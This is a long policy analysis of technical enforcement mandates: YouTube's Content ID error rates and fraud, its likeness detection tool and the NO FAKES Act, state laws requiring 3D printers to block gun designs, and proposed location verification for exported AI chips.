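YouTube's first report implied that about 2.2 million claims were overturned in the first half of 2021. In *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, Keller (2021) took the figures as proof that "overblocking is real". The number of mistakes was large, although most claims divert advertising money and leave the video online. YouTube emphasized the low rate of disputes, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation accused it of spin meant to reassure the big studios and labels.

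A low dispute rate is weak evidence that claims are right. Most videos earn so little that a dispute isn't worth the trouble. Uploaders may also reasonably doubt that a claimant will rule against itself. YouTube warns on its help page that disputing a claim without a valid reason may lead to a removal request and a strike. Someone who depends on a channel for a living may sensibly give up one video's income to avoid that risk.

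Uploaders win two-thirds of disputes, a figure that can overstate how often claims are wrong. Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* explains that uploaders win when the claimant releases the claim or fails to answer in time. A claimant may let a correct claim lapse because it is worth only a few cents. The uploaders who dispute also presumably have the strongest cases, so their success rate can't be applied to all claims.

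Any estimate of the total number of wrong claims depends mainly on what share of them uploaders successfully dispute, which nobody knows. The table shows the totals that the 2025 figures would imply under three invented values for that share, counting every successful dispute as a wrong claim.

| Share of wrong claims that uploaders dispute and win | Wrong claims in 2025 | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
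| All of them | 8.7 million | 0.35% |
| One in ten | 87 million | 3.5% |
| One in fifty | 433 million | 17% |

### An audit with known answers

Sverrir Arnórsson, Stefan Bechtold, Christian Peukert and Catherine Tucker uploaded thousands of private videos containing music whose legal status they had already established, and recorded which ones Content ID claimed. *Out of Tune*, the project's public abstract by Bechtold, Arnórsson and Peukert, reports that Content ID failed to flag 45% of the videos it should have flagged, and flagged 45% of those it should have left alone.

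The team's more detailed results are still preliminary. The researchers uploaded 4,000 copyrighted commercial recordings, and Content ID flagged 54.7% of them. When it made a claim, it identified the right work 97.9% of the time. The researchers also uploaded 790 recordings of classical pieces. The compositions were out of copyright, and the performers had released the recordings under free licences that YouTube's rules exclude from Content ID. None should have received a claim, but 45.4% did.

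The software was therefore good at recognising music but much worse at enforcing the law. Matching accuracy is the share of claims that identify the right work. Legal accuracy depends on whether the work is still in copyright, whether the claimant owns it and whether the uploader has permission. A claim on a Haydn quartet can identify the piece correctly and still be legally wrong, because Haydn died in 1809 and the quartet is out of copyright. Better fingerprinting would not fix this error, which comes from the information attached to the reference file.

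Missing reference files probably explain most of the protected recordings that Content ID did not flag. It flagged the major labels' recordings far more often than those of independent labels, and the abstract attributes such imbalances mainly to YouTube's rules about who can use the system. A small label can use it through an intermediary, which takes a fee or a share of the revenue. The 45% of recordings that went unflagged can't be read as the software's failure rate, because some owners had no access to the system and some independent musicians may be happy for people to use their songs.

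The classical sample doesn't provide an overall error rate either. Classical music is unusually hard for the software, which has to distinguish between performances of the same score and often mistook a free recording for a commercial one. The researchers also chose this sample because any claim on it would be wrong. The 45.4% is the false positive rate for one kind of music. The share of claims that are wrong also depends on how common that music is on YouTube.

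If 100 of 10,000 uploads containing music used free classical recordings of this kind, Content ID would make about 45 wrong claims and 5,415 justified ones at the rates in the audit. Fewer than 1% of its claims would be wrong. If half of the uploads used such recordings, about 45% of its claims would be wrong. The difference comes entirely from the base rate of free recordings. These figures exclude fair use disputes, which the audit did not test.

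Content ID shows that a system can be badly wrong for a particular group even when its overall figures look excellent. People who post free classical recordings are a tiny share of YouTube's users, so errors that affect them barely change the average. A misuse classifier could have the same problem with toxicologists or security researchers, so its developer should measure its errors for those groups separately.

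### Fair use and the cost of arguing

Content ID can measure how much of a song a video contains, but it cannot determine why the song is there. A critic who plays twenty seconds of a song to explain why it fails may have a strong fair use defence. The software matches this video in much the same way as one that uses those twenty seconds as background music.

In 2020, Content ID several times claimed a video posted by the Engelberg Center at New York University's law school. The video showed a panel discussion in which experts played short pieces of songs to explain how courts decide whether one song copies another. The center's lawyers were confident that this was fair use, but they could not find out from YouTube whether the center might lose its whole channel if it kept fighting the claims. The claims disappeared only after they used personal contacts at the company, and few uploaders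 have such contacts or the center's legal expertise.

EFF interviewed three long-time video makers for a white paper and found that Content ID dominated their creative work and that they believed they had no choice but to be on YouTube. A sample of three chosen by a campaigning group can't show how common this is. But Content ID could plausibly influence what people make without leaving much evidence, because a video maker who cuts a clip to avoid a claim never appears in the dispute statistics.

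Courts have done little to limit Content ID claims. In Lenz v. Universal, which concerned a home video of a dancing toddler, an appeals court ruled that copyright owners must consider fair use before they send a takedown notice. An automatic claim that diverts advertising money is not a takedown notice, so the ruling probably does not cover it. Most claims never reach the formal takedown stage, where the law clearly applies.

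Some people have tried to exploit the filter to suppress videos that have nothing to do with music. In 2021, a sheriff's deputy in Oakland, California, played a Taylor Swift song while an activist was filming and said this would keep the video off YouTube. The plan failed, and the video spread widely.

### False owners

Anyone who supplies a reference file for something they do not own can claim other people's videos, sometimes by accident. A news channel once uploaded a programme containing Mars rover footage from NASA, whose footage is generally free for anyone to use. Content ID then made claims against other channels that had used it, including NASA's own. A bad reference file can affect thousands of videos, while a takedown notice with the same mistake would have affected one.

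Content ID can also be used for fraud. Starting in 2017, two men in the United States falsely claimed to control the rights to more than 50,000 songs, many by Spanish-language musicians, and collected over $23 million in royalties from YouTube. They did not need direct access to Content ID because they worked through a company that had it. The scheme lasted about four years, partly because the real owners could not easily see who was collecting their royalties. Both men pleaded guilty, and one was sentenced to almost six years in prison.

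The audit's abstract attributes its 45% rate of wrongful claims to "copyright trolls", people who claim works they have no right to. That plausibly explains some of the claims, but others could come from a false match between two performances or an honest mistake about who controls a composition, so it is hard to prove intent from a list of claims.

YouTube restricts access to Content ID to limit this kind of abuse. Anyone can request a removal through its public web form, and YouTube's reviewers judged that more than 6% of the requests made that way in 2025 were probably false claims of ownership. That rate of attempted abuse was over ten times higher than for YouTube's other copyright tools. Opening Content ID to everyone would protect more small musicians, but it would also let more fraudsters act automatically against thousands of videos. One sensible compromise would be to let many more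 people search for matches, but allow only those who have proved ownership to block videos or collect money from them.

AI companies face a related choice when they offer trusted access. They need to verify who someone is and consider what that person could do with the extra access if they were approved by mistake.

### Copies that the system misses

Content ID misses some copies even when it has a reference file. Google attributes this to very brief uses and to uploaders who deliberately alter the sound or picture. Viewers can still follow an altered film, but its fingerprint may no longer be close enough to the original's to match. Looser matching would catch more of these copies but also flag more works that are merely similar. Google adjusts the software as new evasion methods appear, so each method tends to work only for a while.

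TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows* describes an investigation that found unauthorised uploads with more than 250 million views in total. Many were films posted between July 2024 and May 2025. They included Disney's remake of *Lilo & Stitch*, which over 200,000 people watched on YouTube around the time it opened in cinemas. According to the article, this may have cost Disney millions of dollars. At about $11 a ticket, the loss would be about $2.2 million if all those viewers would otherwise have gone to the cinema, but many would not have.

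YouTube replied that Content ID had flagged 2.2 billion videos in the past year, but the number of copies a system catches does not show how many it misses. Still, a few hundred million views of missed copies are few for a site with billions of views a day. Copyright owners can tolerate that many because they need to protect their overall income, and most people will not search for an altered copy of a film they can rent.

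### Faces as reference files

YouTube has applied the design of Content ID to people's faces in a tool called likeness detection, which it announced with the talent agency CAA in December 2024 and tested with well-known video makers in 2025. To enroll, a person must be over 18, show a government-issued ID and record a short selfie video (Rijo, *Likeness detection*, 2026). YouTube converts the video into a mathematical description of the face and checks each new upload against it once, but does not scan older videos.

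YouTube's likeness detection tool looks for videos in which AI appears to have altered or created an enrolled person's face, and queues possible matches for that person to review. The person can request removal on privacy grounds, make a copyright complaint if the video also copies their footage, or leave the video online. YouTube does not grant every removal request, and considers whether the video is parody or satire. It plays a smaller role in copyright disputes, which it leaves to the two sides.

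Since August 2026 a match can also lead to a likeness claim, which can block a video completely. *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026) lists the grounds on which an uploader can object: the person consented, the video is parody, satire or in the public interest, AI did not make or alter it, or the person does not appear in it. A likeness claim doesn't put a strike on the channel and offers no option to share the revenue. YouTube did not say in its announcement how long a review takes, whether a human always carries it out or how many disputes succeed.

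This design avoids one of Content ID's main weaknesses, because a person who enrols a face has to prove that it is theirs, while a music company only has to declare that it owns a song. Enrolled people also earn no revenue from matches, which removes the motive behind the Spanish-language royalty fraud. But faces are harder to handle than songs. Most videos of a famous person are probably genuine, such as interviews and news reports, so the software must also detect AI editing. People also have reasons other than money to block a video, especially if it makes fun of them. In March 2026 YouTube opened the tool to a trial group of government officials, candidates and journalists, whose critics are the people that an exception for satire should protect.

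The tool also raises a privacy concern, because people must give Google a biometric record of their face to find out who is using it. Google keeps the selfie video, the person's legal name and the face template for up to three years after they last sign in, or until they turn the tool off. Google says it stores nothing about people who appear in the scanned videos but have not enrolled, and that it needs separate consent to use someone's face or voice to improve its detection software.

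In May 2026 YouTube opened its likeness detection tool to every creator aged 18 or over, although the company still calls it experimental and does not offer it in every country. In September YouTube added voice matching to make the results more accurate, according to *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026). On 4 December it began to introduce a separate tool that finds AI imitations of a participating artist's singing voice. *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (Diab, 2026) presents this tool as a continuation of the thinking behind Content ID. TikTok was testing its own likeness detection tool in July, according to *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool* (Priyadarshini, 2026).

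### The NO FAKES Act

YouTube built likeness detection, as it had Content ID, without a federal law that required it, but such a law may follow. The NO FAKES Act would give every American a federal intellectual property right in their voice and visual likeness, let them sue over unauthorised AI replicas, and require platforms to remove those replicas. It would go well beyond the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers only intimate images. YouTube endorsed the bill in April 2025. Complying would cost YouTube less than it would cost most of its rivals, since YouTube already has much of the necessary technology.

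The version that senators introduced in 2025 also relied on fingerprints to keep a removed replica from reappearing. EFF objected that this would add a new set of unreliable filters to the existing copyright filters. The objection is reasonable, because a fingerprint can identify another copy of a clip but can't show whether someone reposted it to deceive people or to expose it as a fake.

The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the 2026 version of the NO FAKES Act on 18 June (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). On 30 September its Republican sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, tried to pass it through a procedure that skips a formal vote but fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, who had voted for the bill in committee, objected. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026),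 he had free speech concerns, including whether the bill might cover satire from sites like The Onion or the AI-made videos that President Trump shares. Blackburn denied that it threatened free speech, and the Democratic co-sponsor, Chris Coons, called it the most thoroughly prepared AI bill in Congress.

It was still a bill in mid-November. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

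## Laws requiring 3D printers to refuse gun parts

YouTube can check a video because every upload passes through its servers. A 3D printer sits on its owner's desk and builds objects from design files, usually in thin layers of melted plastic. People have used them to make guns since 2013. In 2026, New York and California passed laws intended to make new printers check each design and refuse to print a gun. Neither requirement is in force yet, and both depend on a finding that the technology works.

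The laws apply DRM's approach to a physical danger by requiring a software lock that would restrict what owners can do with their printers. Film studios could get manufacturers to build such a lock into DVD players because the manufacturers needed the studios' keys. A printer needs no key to read a gun design, so a state that wants a lock has to ban the sale of printers without one.

### Where a printer could check a design

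A design file describes the surface of an object, often as a mesh of small triangles. A program called a slicer cuts the shape into layers and converts them into instructions for moving the print head. The printer's built-in software, called firmware, carries out those instructions.

Washington State's *House Bill 2321* (2026) described three ways to add a check. The firmware could screen the instructions before printing. The printer could accept jobs from only one slicer, which would screen each design. Or it could accept jobs from several approved slicers, identified by a digital watermark or something similar. Firmware screening is the hardest to do well, because the software has to work out the shape from a long list of movements, often on a cheap processor. The slicer options are closer to DVD encryption, in which a disc played only on licensed equipment.

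### What California passed

Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 2047 in February 2026, with the gun-control group Everytown for Gun Safety as its sponsor. The Assembly passed it in May by 58 votes to 19. The June version, set out in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), would require the state's Department of Justice to publish performance standards by September 2028 and, from December 2029, ban the sale of printers without blocking technology. Public lawyers could seek up to $25,000 for each violation. Anyone who disabled the technology to make firearms would commit a misdemeanor.

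The legislature removed most of this over the summer. The Department of Justice had warned that the work was beyond its technical expertise and that it could not say how it would carry out the bill, according to the California Legislature's *AB 2047*. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) found no existing performance standard for this kind of software. Senators dropped the crime, the right to sue and the fixed deadlines, according to successive summaries in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026). The mid-August version had no ban on sales, but an amendment on 28 August restored one. The legislature passed the bill three days later, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 26 September.

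The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), makes the sales ban depend on ASTM International, a private organisation that publishes technical standards. The department must start checking every quarter, by July 2027 at the latest, whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. If it has, and the standard shows that blocking is feasible, the department has 24 months to set minimum performance standards for printers. The sales ban begins a year after that. If ASTM has published nothing by July 2029, the department can stop checking. Committee staff had heard that ASTM would publish a few months before September 2028. If so, and the department takes its full two years, the ban will start around the middle of 2031.

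The act contains no penalty for selling an unequipped printer or for disabling the blocking technology. Prosecutors could probably use California's general law against unlawful business practices to pursue sellers. The June version exempted printers made for licensed gun manufacturers and for aerospace, medical and engineering companies, but the final text exempts only printers used exclusively to make props for the entertainment industry. The department may add other exceptions. People can keep the printers they own, but the text makes no exception for reselling them.

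Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, predicted that ASTM would never issue a standard because detection cannot work, which would leave the act without effect. This prediction seems too confident, given what committee staff had heard about ASTM's plans. But printer manufacturers help write ASTM's standards and would have to pay for the blocking technology, so the companies the law regulates will influence whether it ever applies to them.

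### New York, Washington and Colorado

About a third of American states already restrict home-made guns without serial numbers, according to PBS's *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers from making guns*. Those laws regulate the people who make the guns, but New York was the first state to pass a law regulating the printers.

| | Measure | Outcome in 2026 | Rule for printers | Penalties |
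|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | AB 2047 | Signed 26 September | Sales ban one year after the state sets standards | None in the act |
| New York | Part of budget bill S9005 | Signed 27 May | Sales ban one year after the state issues rules | $5,000 per product for gun industry members |
| Washington | HB 2321 | Died in committee | Sales ban from July 2027 | For companies, a felony with a fine of up to $15,000 |
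| Colorado | HB 1144 | Signed | None | For printing a gun, a misdemeanor, then a felony |

New York's legislature passed its version as part of a budget bill on 21 May, by 39 votes to 22 in the Senate and 93 to 47 in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) gives a group of experts a year to recommend minimum standards. If the group decides that blocking is not feasible, the state need not issue rules until the group changes its mind. Otherwise, the deadlines add up to about three years. The fine applies only to the gun industry, but the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) also lets the attorney general seek court orders against any seller and lets people who suffer damage sue.

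Washington's bill would have required blocking that even "a user with significant technical skill" could not defeat. Neither DVD encryption nor Denuvo met that standard. Washington State Legislature's *HB 2321* (2026) shows no action after the bill went to a committee on 12 January, and BillTrack50's *WA HB2321* (2026) lists it as dead two months later. The state did enact HB 2320, a separate law on home-made guns, which Everytown announced in March in *Washington Governor Signs Landmark Bill to Address Threat of 3D-Printed Ghost Guns* (2026).

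The Colorado General Assembly's *Prohibit Three-Dimensional Printing Firearms & Components* (2026) punishes people who print working guns or gun components, with exceptions for licensed manufacturers and gunsmithing courses. It does not regulate the printers themselves. In Moms Demand Action's *Governor Polis Signs HB 1144 into Law*, campaigners asked the state to require blocking technology next.

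### Judging a part by its shape

The simplest detector compares each design with a library of known gun files, much as Content ID compares videos with reference files. New York's law allows the state to build such a library and add scans of guns the police have seized. This method could work reasonably well against a beginner who downloads a popular design and prints it unchanged, but it cannot recognise a design that isn't in the library.

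To catch new designs, software has to check whether a shape looks like a gun part. One established method picks many random pairs of points on an object's surface, measures the distance between each pair and plots how often each distance occurs. Objects with similar shapes tend to produce similar plots. In 2018 Giao Pham and colleagues trained a neural network on such plots to recognise weapons.

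But a part's shape alone does not show what it is for. A gun barrel is a tube, and a spring in a pistol may look like one in a door lock. *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (Udinmwen, 2026) warned that software could mistake ordinary machine parts for gun components. Stevenson gave the example of a hand drill, which somewhat resembles a weapon. If the software allows drills, designers can make guns that look like drills.

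These critics slightly overstate the problem. A pistol frame has a fairly distinctive shape, and California's act covers firearms and the devices that turn them into machine guns, so it does not require a printer to block every spring. But a conversion device can be small and simple, and New York's law also covers any "major component of a firearm", which probably includes the barrel. People can also alter a design or divide it into parts that look harmless on their own, and a detector sensitive enough to catch those parts would also block more pipes and brackets.

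Gun parts are also likely to be a tiny share of what people print. Suppose, using invented figures, that owners print ten million objects and 100 of them are gun parts. A detector that catches 95% of the gun parts and wrongly flags one in 1,000 other objects would stop 95 gun parts and about 10,000 harmless objects, so fewer than 1% of its refusals would be correct. An AI company can send a doubtful conversation to a human reviewer, but a printer that decides on its own can only refuse. California's act gives the owner no way to appeal.

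Everytown told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the technology already exists, but the committee's long extract from its letter contains no measured error rate. The Public Safety Committee's staff expected some false positives and false negatives but gave no rate either. Error rates would have to be measured on a realistic mix of print jobs, because a test on famous gun designs would show little about how often a detector blocks harmless parts, such as a plumber's bracket. The June version of the bill required the state to set acceptable rates for both kinds of error. The final text does not mention error rates, so the department will have to decide whether to include them.

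### Why banknotes were easier

Colour copiers and image software have blocked the copying of banknotes for more than twenty years. Many notes carry a pattern of small rings that copiers detect. Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, identified the pattern in 2002. A group of central banks also developed detection software, which Adobe built into Photoshop in 2003.

The central banks had several advantages. They design the notes, so they can print a mark on them for machines to detect. There are few designs, and each stays in use for years. A forged note has to look real to be worth anything, so it will probably carry the features the software looks for. Hardly anyone has a lawful need for an accurate copy of a banknote. A few large companies made most colour copiers, so the banks could reach agreements with them.

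Almost none of this is true of printed guns. Their designers will not add a mark to help a detector, and they publish new versions all the time. A gun part can work without looking like any other gun part, and many of the shapes have lawful uses. Many companies make 3D printers, and hobbyists build their own from common components. Even with the banks' advantages, the control on banknotes did not end digital forgery. By the 2010s, inkjet and laser printers were producing a large share of the counterfeit dollars that American authorities seized.

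### The sponsors' case

Supporters of AB 2047 worry about "ghost guns", which people can make or assemble without a background check. These guns have no serial number, so the police cannot trace them to a buyer. California's police recovered three ghost guns in connection with suspected crimes in 2013 and nearly 11,000 in 2021, or 18.5% of all the crime guns they reported that year. Everytown found that recoveries of 3D-printed guns rose by 1,000% between 2020 and 2024.

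The recent trend in ghost guns is less alarming. *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026) reports state figures showing that recoveries fell 17% in 2025 and were 37% lower than in 2021. The total includes guns assembled from kits, which California restricted in 2022, so printed guns could be spreading even as the total falls. Everytown calls printed guns the next wave of the problem. But neither Senate committee gave the number of guns behind the 1,000% increase, which could still be small if the increase started from a very low base.

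The individual cases are also mixed. In February 2026 police in San Jose arrested a teenager who had two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns in a bedroom. A printer that refused known designs might well have stopped the teenager from making them. Bauer-Kahan also cited a raid in Santa Rosa in which police seized three printers and 167 guns. But 150 of the guns had obliterated serial numbers, which suggests that they came from a factory, since a home-printed gun has no serial number to remove.

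The best argument for blocking is that it doesn't have to stop everyone. Everytown wants to deter teenagers who might be tempted to print a gun at home, and many of them would use a ready-made printer and a popular file. California already bans unlicensed people from printing guns, but that law can usually be enforced only after the gun exists. Moms Demand Action's *LEADING THE WAY* (2026) lists several cases from summer 2026 involving convicted felons and conversion devices. People who make guns to sell have more reason to get around a block, and the EFF points out that they can build a printer that has none.

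### Open firmware and private designs

Opponents of AB 2047 included gun-rights groups, the ACLU's California branch, the repair company iFixit and several shared hobbyist workshops. Techdirt's *New York’s New 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful* quotes an open-hardware supporter who says that nobody makes lathes "phone home before turning metal". Many printers run open-source firmware, so owners can change or replace it to remove any check it contains. A manufacturer that wants a reliable block therefore has a reason to lock the printer against other firmware, and section 1201 might then make breaking that lock legally risky.

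Approved slicers would cause a similar problem. A slicer has to prove to the printer that it is the approved version, usually with a secret key, but a key is hard to hide in open-source code, which anyone can read. Linux users had the same difficulty with DVDs. A printer that accepts jobs only from the manufacturer's own slicer would also give the manufacturer control over its customers, which it could use to favour its own plastic, as Lexmark tried to do with toner.

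A coalition of technology and civil-rights groups told the Public Safety Committee that the bill would lead to surveillance of every design. The groups argued that printers lack the computing power to check designs, so manufacturers would have to check them on their own servers. They also feared that manufacturers or governments would later use the system to block politically sensitive objects or enforce patents. Surveillance is a real risk, but it isn't inevitable, because a slicer runs on an ordinary computer that could compare a design with a downloaded list of signatures. Efforts to stop counterfeiting give some support to the fear that such a system would grow. Many colour laser printers put tiny yellow dots on every page, and in 2005 EFF showed that the dots on one model recorded the printer's serial number and the time of printing.

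The California Police Chiefs Association replied that the bill would not stop anyone from owning a printer or using it lawfully. The June version also allowed designs compatible with open-source software if they were as hard to defeat as other designs. EFF's *We Can Still Stop California’s 3D Printer Surveillance Scheme* (2026) objected that the amendments made the bill more confusing without addressing the risks to privacy and speech. It is unclear whether courts would treat the requirement as a limit on speech. The Judiciary Committee noted that blocking software mainly controls a machine, and that a federal appeals court ruled in 2026 that computer code needs an expressive purpose to qualify for constitutional protection.

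The later amendments did more for owners by removing the crime, so someone who changes a printer's firmware commits no offence under the act. A separate clause protects people from lawsuits under the state's ban on distributing gun files if they share the files solely to develop or test blocking technology. Outside testers of DVD encryption and music watermarks had much weaker protection. But the final text no longer mentions open-source designs, and it does not specify whether a manufacturer may copy its customers' files to its own servers or how long it may keep them.

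## AI chips that report their location

The printer laws cover one kind of machine, but in 2002 the film studios asked Congress to require copy protection in almost every digital device. That proposal failed, and so did a later rule for television receivers. Congress is now close to requiring location verification for the advanced AI chips that American companies export, so that officials can tell when a chip has gone to a country that is barred from buying it. The chip requirement would be less restrictive than the studios' proposal, because a chip that fails the check would keep working.

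### Two mandates for copyright

Ernest Hollings, a Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the studios' bill in March 2002. It would have banned the sale of any "digital media device" without approved copy protection. The definition covered hardware and software that could copy, display or transfer copyrighted works in digital form, which included nearly every computer, music player and operating system. Manufacturers, copyright owners and consumer groups would have had a year to agree on a standard. If they failed to agree, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would have imposed one.

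Disney and News Corporation, which owned the Fox studio, supported the bill. Intel, Microsoft and other technology companies opposed it, as did digital-rights groups. The technology industry was much larger than the film industry, and it would have had to redesign its products to protect other companies' income. Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, also opposed the bill, and it never left committee. In January 2003 the record industry's main trade group agreed with computer companies to oppose laws of this kind.

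The studios had more success at first with digital television. With DVDs, they could offer manufacturers decryption keys in return for signing a licence, but broadcasters send their signal unencrypted, so the studios needed a government rule instead. In 2003 the FCC ordered that receivers made from July 2005 detect the broadcast flag, a code in the signal, and prevent flagged programmes from spreading over the internet. Viacom, which owned CBS, had warned that without such a rule CBS would stop showing programmes in high definition.

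Library associations and consumer groups sued, partly because the flag could stop teachers from using broadcast clips in online courses. In *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005), a federal appeals court struck down the rule two months before it was due to take effect. The judges held that Congress had given the FCC power over transmissions, but not over what a receiver did after a transmission ended, which was what the flag controlled. Congress never granted that power, and CBS kept broadcasting in high definition without the flag.

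The judges did not decide whether the flag would have worked. A control on AI chips that Congress itself enacts would not have the same legal weakness. It would also affect far fewer companies than the Hollings bill would have, and its supporters can cite a rival military power, while the studios could cite only lost sales.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. Smugglers can get round this by buying the chips through a company in a country where the sale is legal and then moving them to a restricted one. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says this indisputably happens, although nobody knows how many chips are involved.

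Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, sponsored the companion bill, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed it. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the original bill covered products in export control categories 3A090 (advanced chips) and 4A090 (computers and components that contain them). Most of these products are meant for data centres, so the Act would not affect an ordinary laptop.

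A House committee rewrote the bill in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the new text, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered product sent abroad. The mechanism must reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, as far as this is practicable with the techniques available when the Act becomes law. The department chooses from several kinds, and one can be enough:

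| Mechanism | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Auditors count the chips at the approved site | It takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous |
| Attestation | A company certifies where the chips are | It relies on the word of a company that may have something to hide |
| Ping-based location check | The chip answers a timed signal from a trusted server | It limits how far away the chip can be but doesn't identify its user |

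Rehman, a blogger who admits having no legal experience, objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections when they ought to be random. The objection is sound, because someone who knows the date of a visit can prepare for it. But "periodic" does not rule out surprise visits, so the Commerce Department could require them in its rules.

According to CSIS, the May 2025 version would also require exporters to report credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip, tampered with it or used it without authorisation. This duty would apply even if the chip sent no data, as a manufacturer might learn of a diversion from a repair request or a customer's complaint.

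Supporters and opponents disagree about whether the Act involves kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" them, but the clause it quotes only says that nobody may read the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area.) The Commerce Department therefore could not use the Act to demand a kill switch, but the clause does not stop a manufacturer from adding one.

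The duty in the committee's text concerns illegal diversion, and an exporter can meet it without monitoring a chip's workloads, the programs it runs.

### How a delay limits a distance

A ping-based check relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key, which proves the chip's identity, and sends it back. The server measures the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply.

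Suppose a company has permission to install a chip in Singapore, and a server there receives the chip's answer 4 milliseconds after querying it. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the signal travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, and the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server. The chip can't be in China, because the nearest province, Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. The chip must in fact be closer than 600 kilometres, because light travels about a third more slowly through optical fibre, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to compute its answer.

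A slow reply is much less informative than a fast one. If the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be 3,000 kilometres away in southern China or in the right building on a congested network. The server can try many times and keep the fastest result, and adding servers in different places can narrow the area. But the check can only show that a chip is close enough, so a chip that never replies fast enough becomes a lead for inspectors.

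The method is hard to fool because the owner can delay a reply, which makes the chip look further away, but can't make it arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says satellite positioning is more precise but easier to fake. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* adds that satellite signals don't get through the walls of a data centre.

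The check only has to establish which country a chip is in. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's figure of about 20 miles for accuracy at best. At the speed of light, 20 miles adds only a fifth of a millisecond to the round trip, so reaching that accuracy would need a nearby server and a network with very little variation in delay. That accuracy would be good enough for Singapore, but not for an approved data centre a few miles from the Chinese border.

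### Cost and reliability

IAPS expected a software-only system, using a network of several dozen servers, to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET more cautiously describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". The two estimates may be compatible, since CSET wants physical inspections to follow up the leads, and inspectors cost more than servers.

The CSET researchers compared the methods on whether someone can verify the result and on how accurate, secure and easy to repeat each method is. They preferred timed pings backed by inspections over inventory software, video inspections and asking owners to mail in chips for examination. Pings become cheaper than inspections as the number of chips grows. They concluded that such a system would produce useful leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that it had significant shortcomings which the debate had largely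 ignored.

A chip that is disconnected from the internet cannot answer a ping, whether a smuggler disconnected it or its owner runs a secure data centre with no outside connection. A missing reply is suspicious only if somebody knows that the chip should have answered. CSET therefore recommends that a single body keep track of where every chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. It also recommends that a certified third party run the servers, to avoid the conflict of interest a manufacturer would face if it found that one of its best customers was breaking the law.

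CSET proposes letting companies choose their own methods at first, with the Commerce Department considering a single mandatory method only after a testing period. This is sensible because there is little published data on how the methods perform in the field. The department should use the trial to measure how often the check flags a chip that hasn't moved. Such a false positive would be easier to correct than one on a 3D printer, because the chip keeps working while an inspector investigates.

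### Where a chip is and what it does

Location checks enforce export controls but do not detect misuse. A chip in an approved data centre in Singapore passes the check even if its user is designing a weapon, and a smuggled chip in Shenzhen fails it even if it is used only for weather forecasting.

Location checks do not fully enforce the aim of the export controls either. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company's customers or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. The article also argues that tracking chips in real time isn't feasible at scale. That seems too strong an objection, since occasional checks would be enough to expose a chip that has moved abroad permanently. But the article is right that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it, and Chinese companies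 already rent advanced chips in foreign data centres. Another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, tries to address this by restricting remote access.

### Nvidia's change of position

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, resisted such measures for much of 2025. That August, the company said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and ..." (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). It argued that any hidden way into a chip would also be open to hackers. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to say this publicly, because China's internet regulator had questioned it over claims that its chips could track their location and be shut down remotely (quoted in Schneier, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, 2025). Customers in other countries might have had the same worry.

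A timed ping needs no secret access and no power to disable the chip, so much of the argument against backdoors doesn't apply to it. The argument still applies in part, because the software that answers the ping could add a security flaw.

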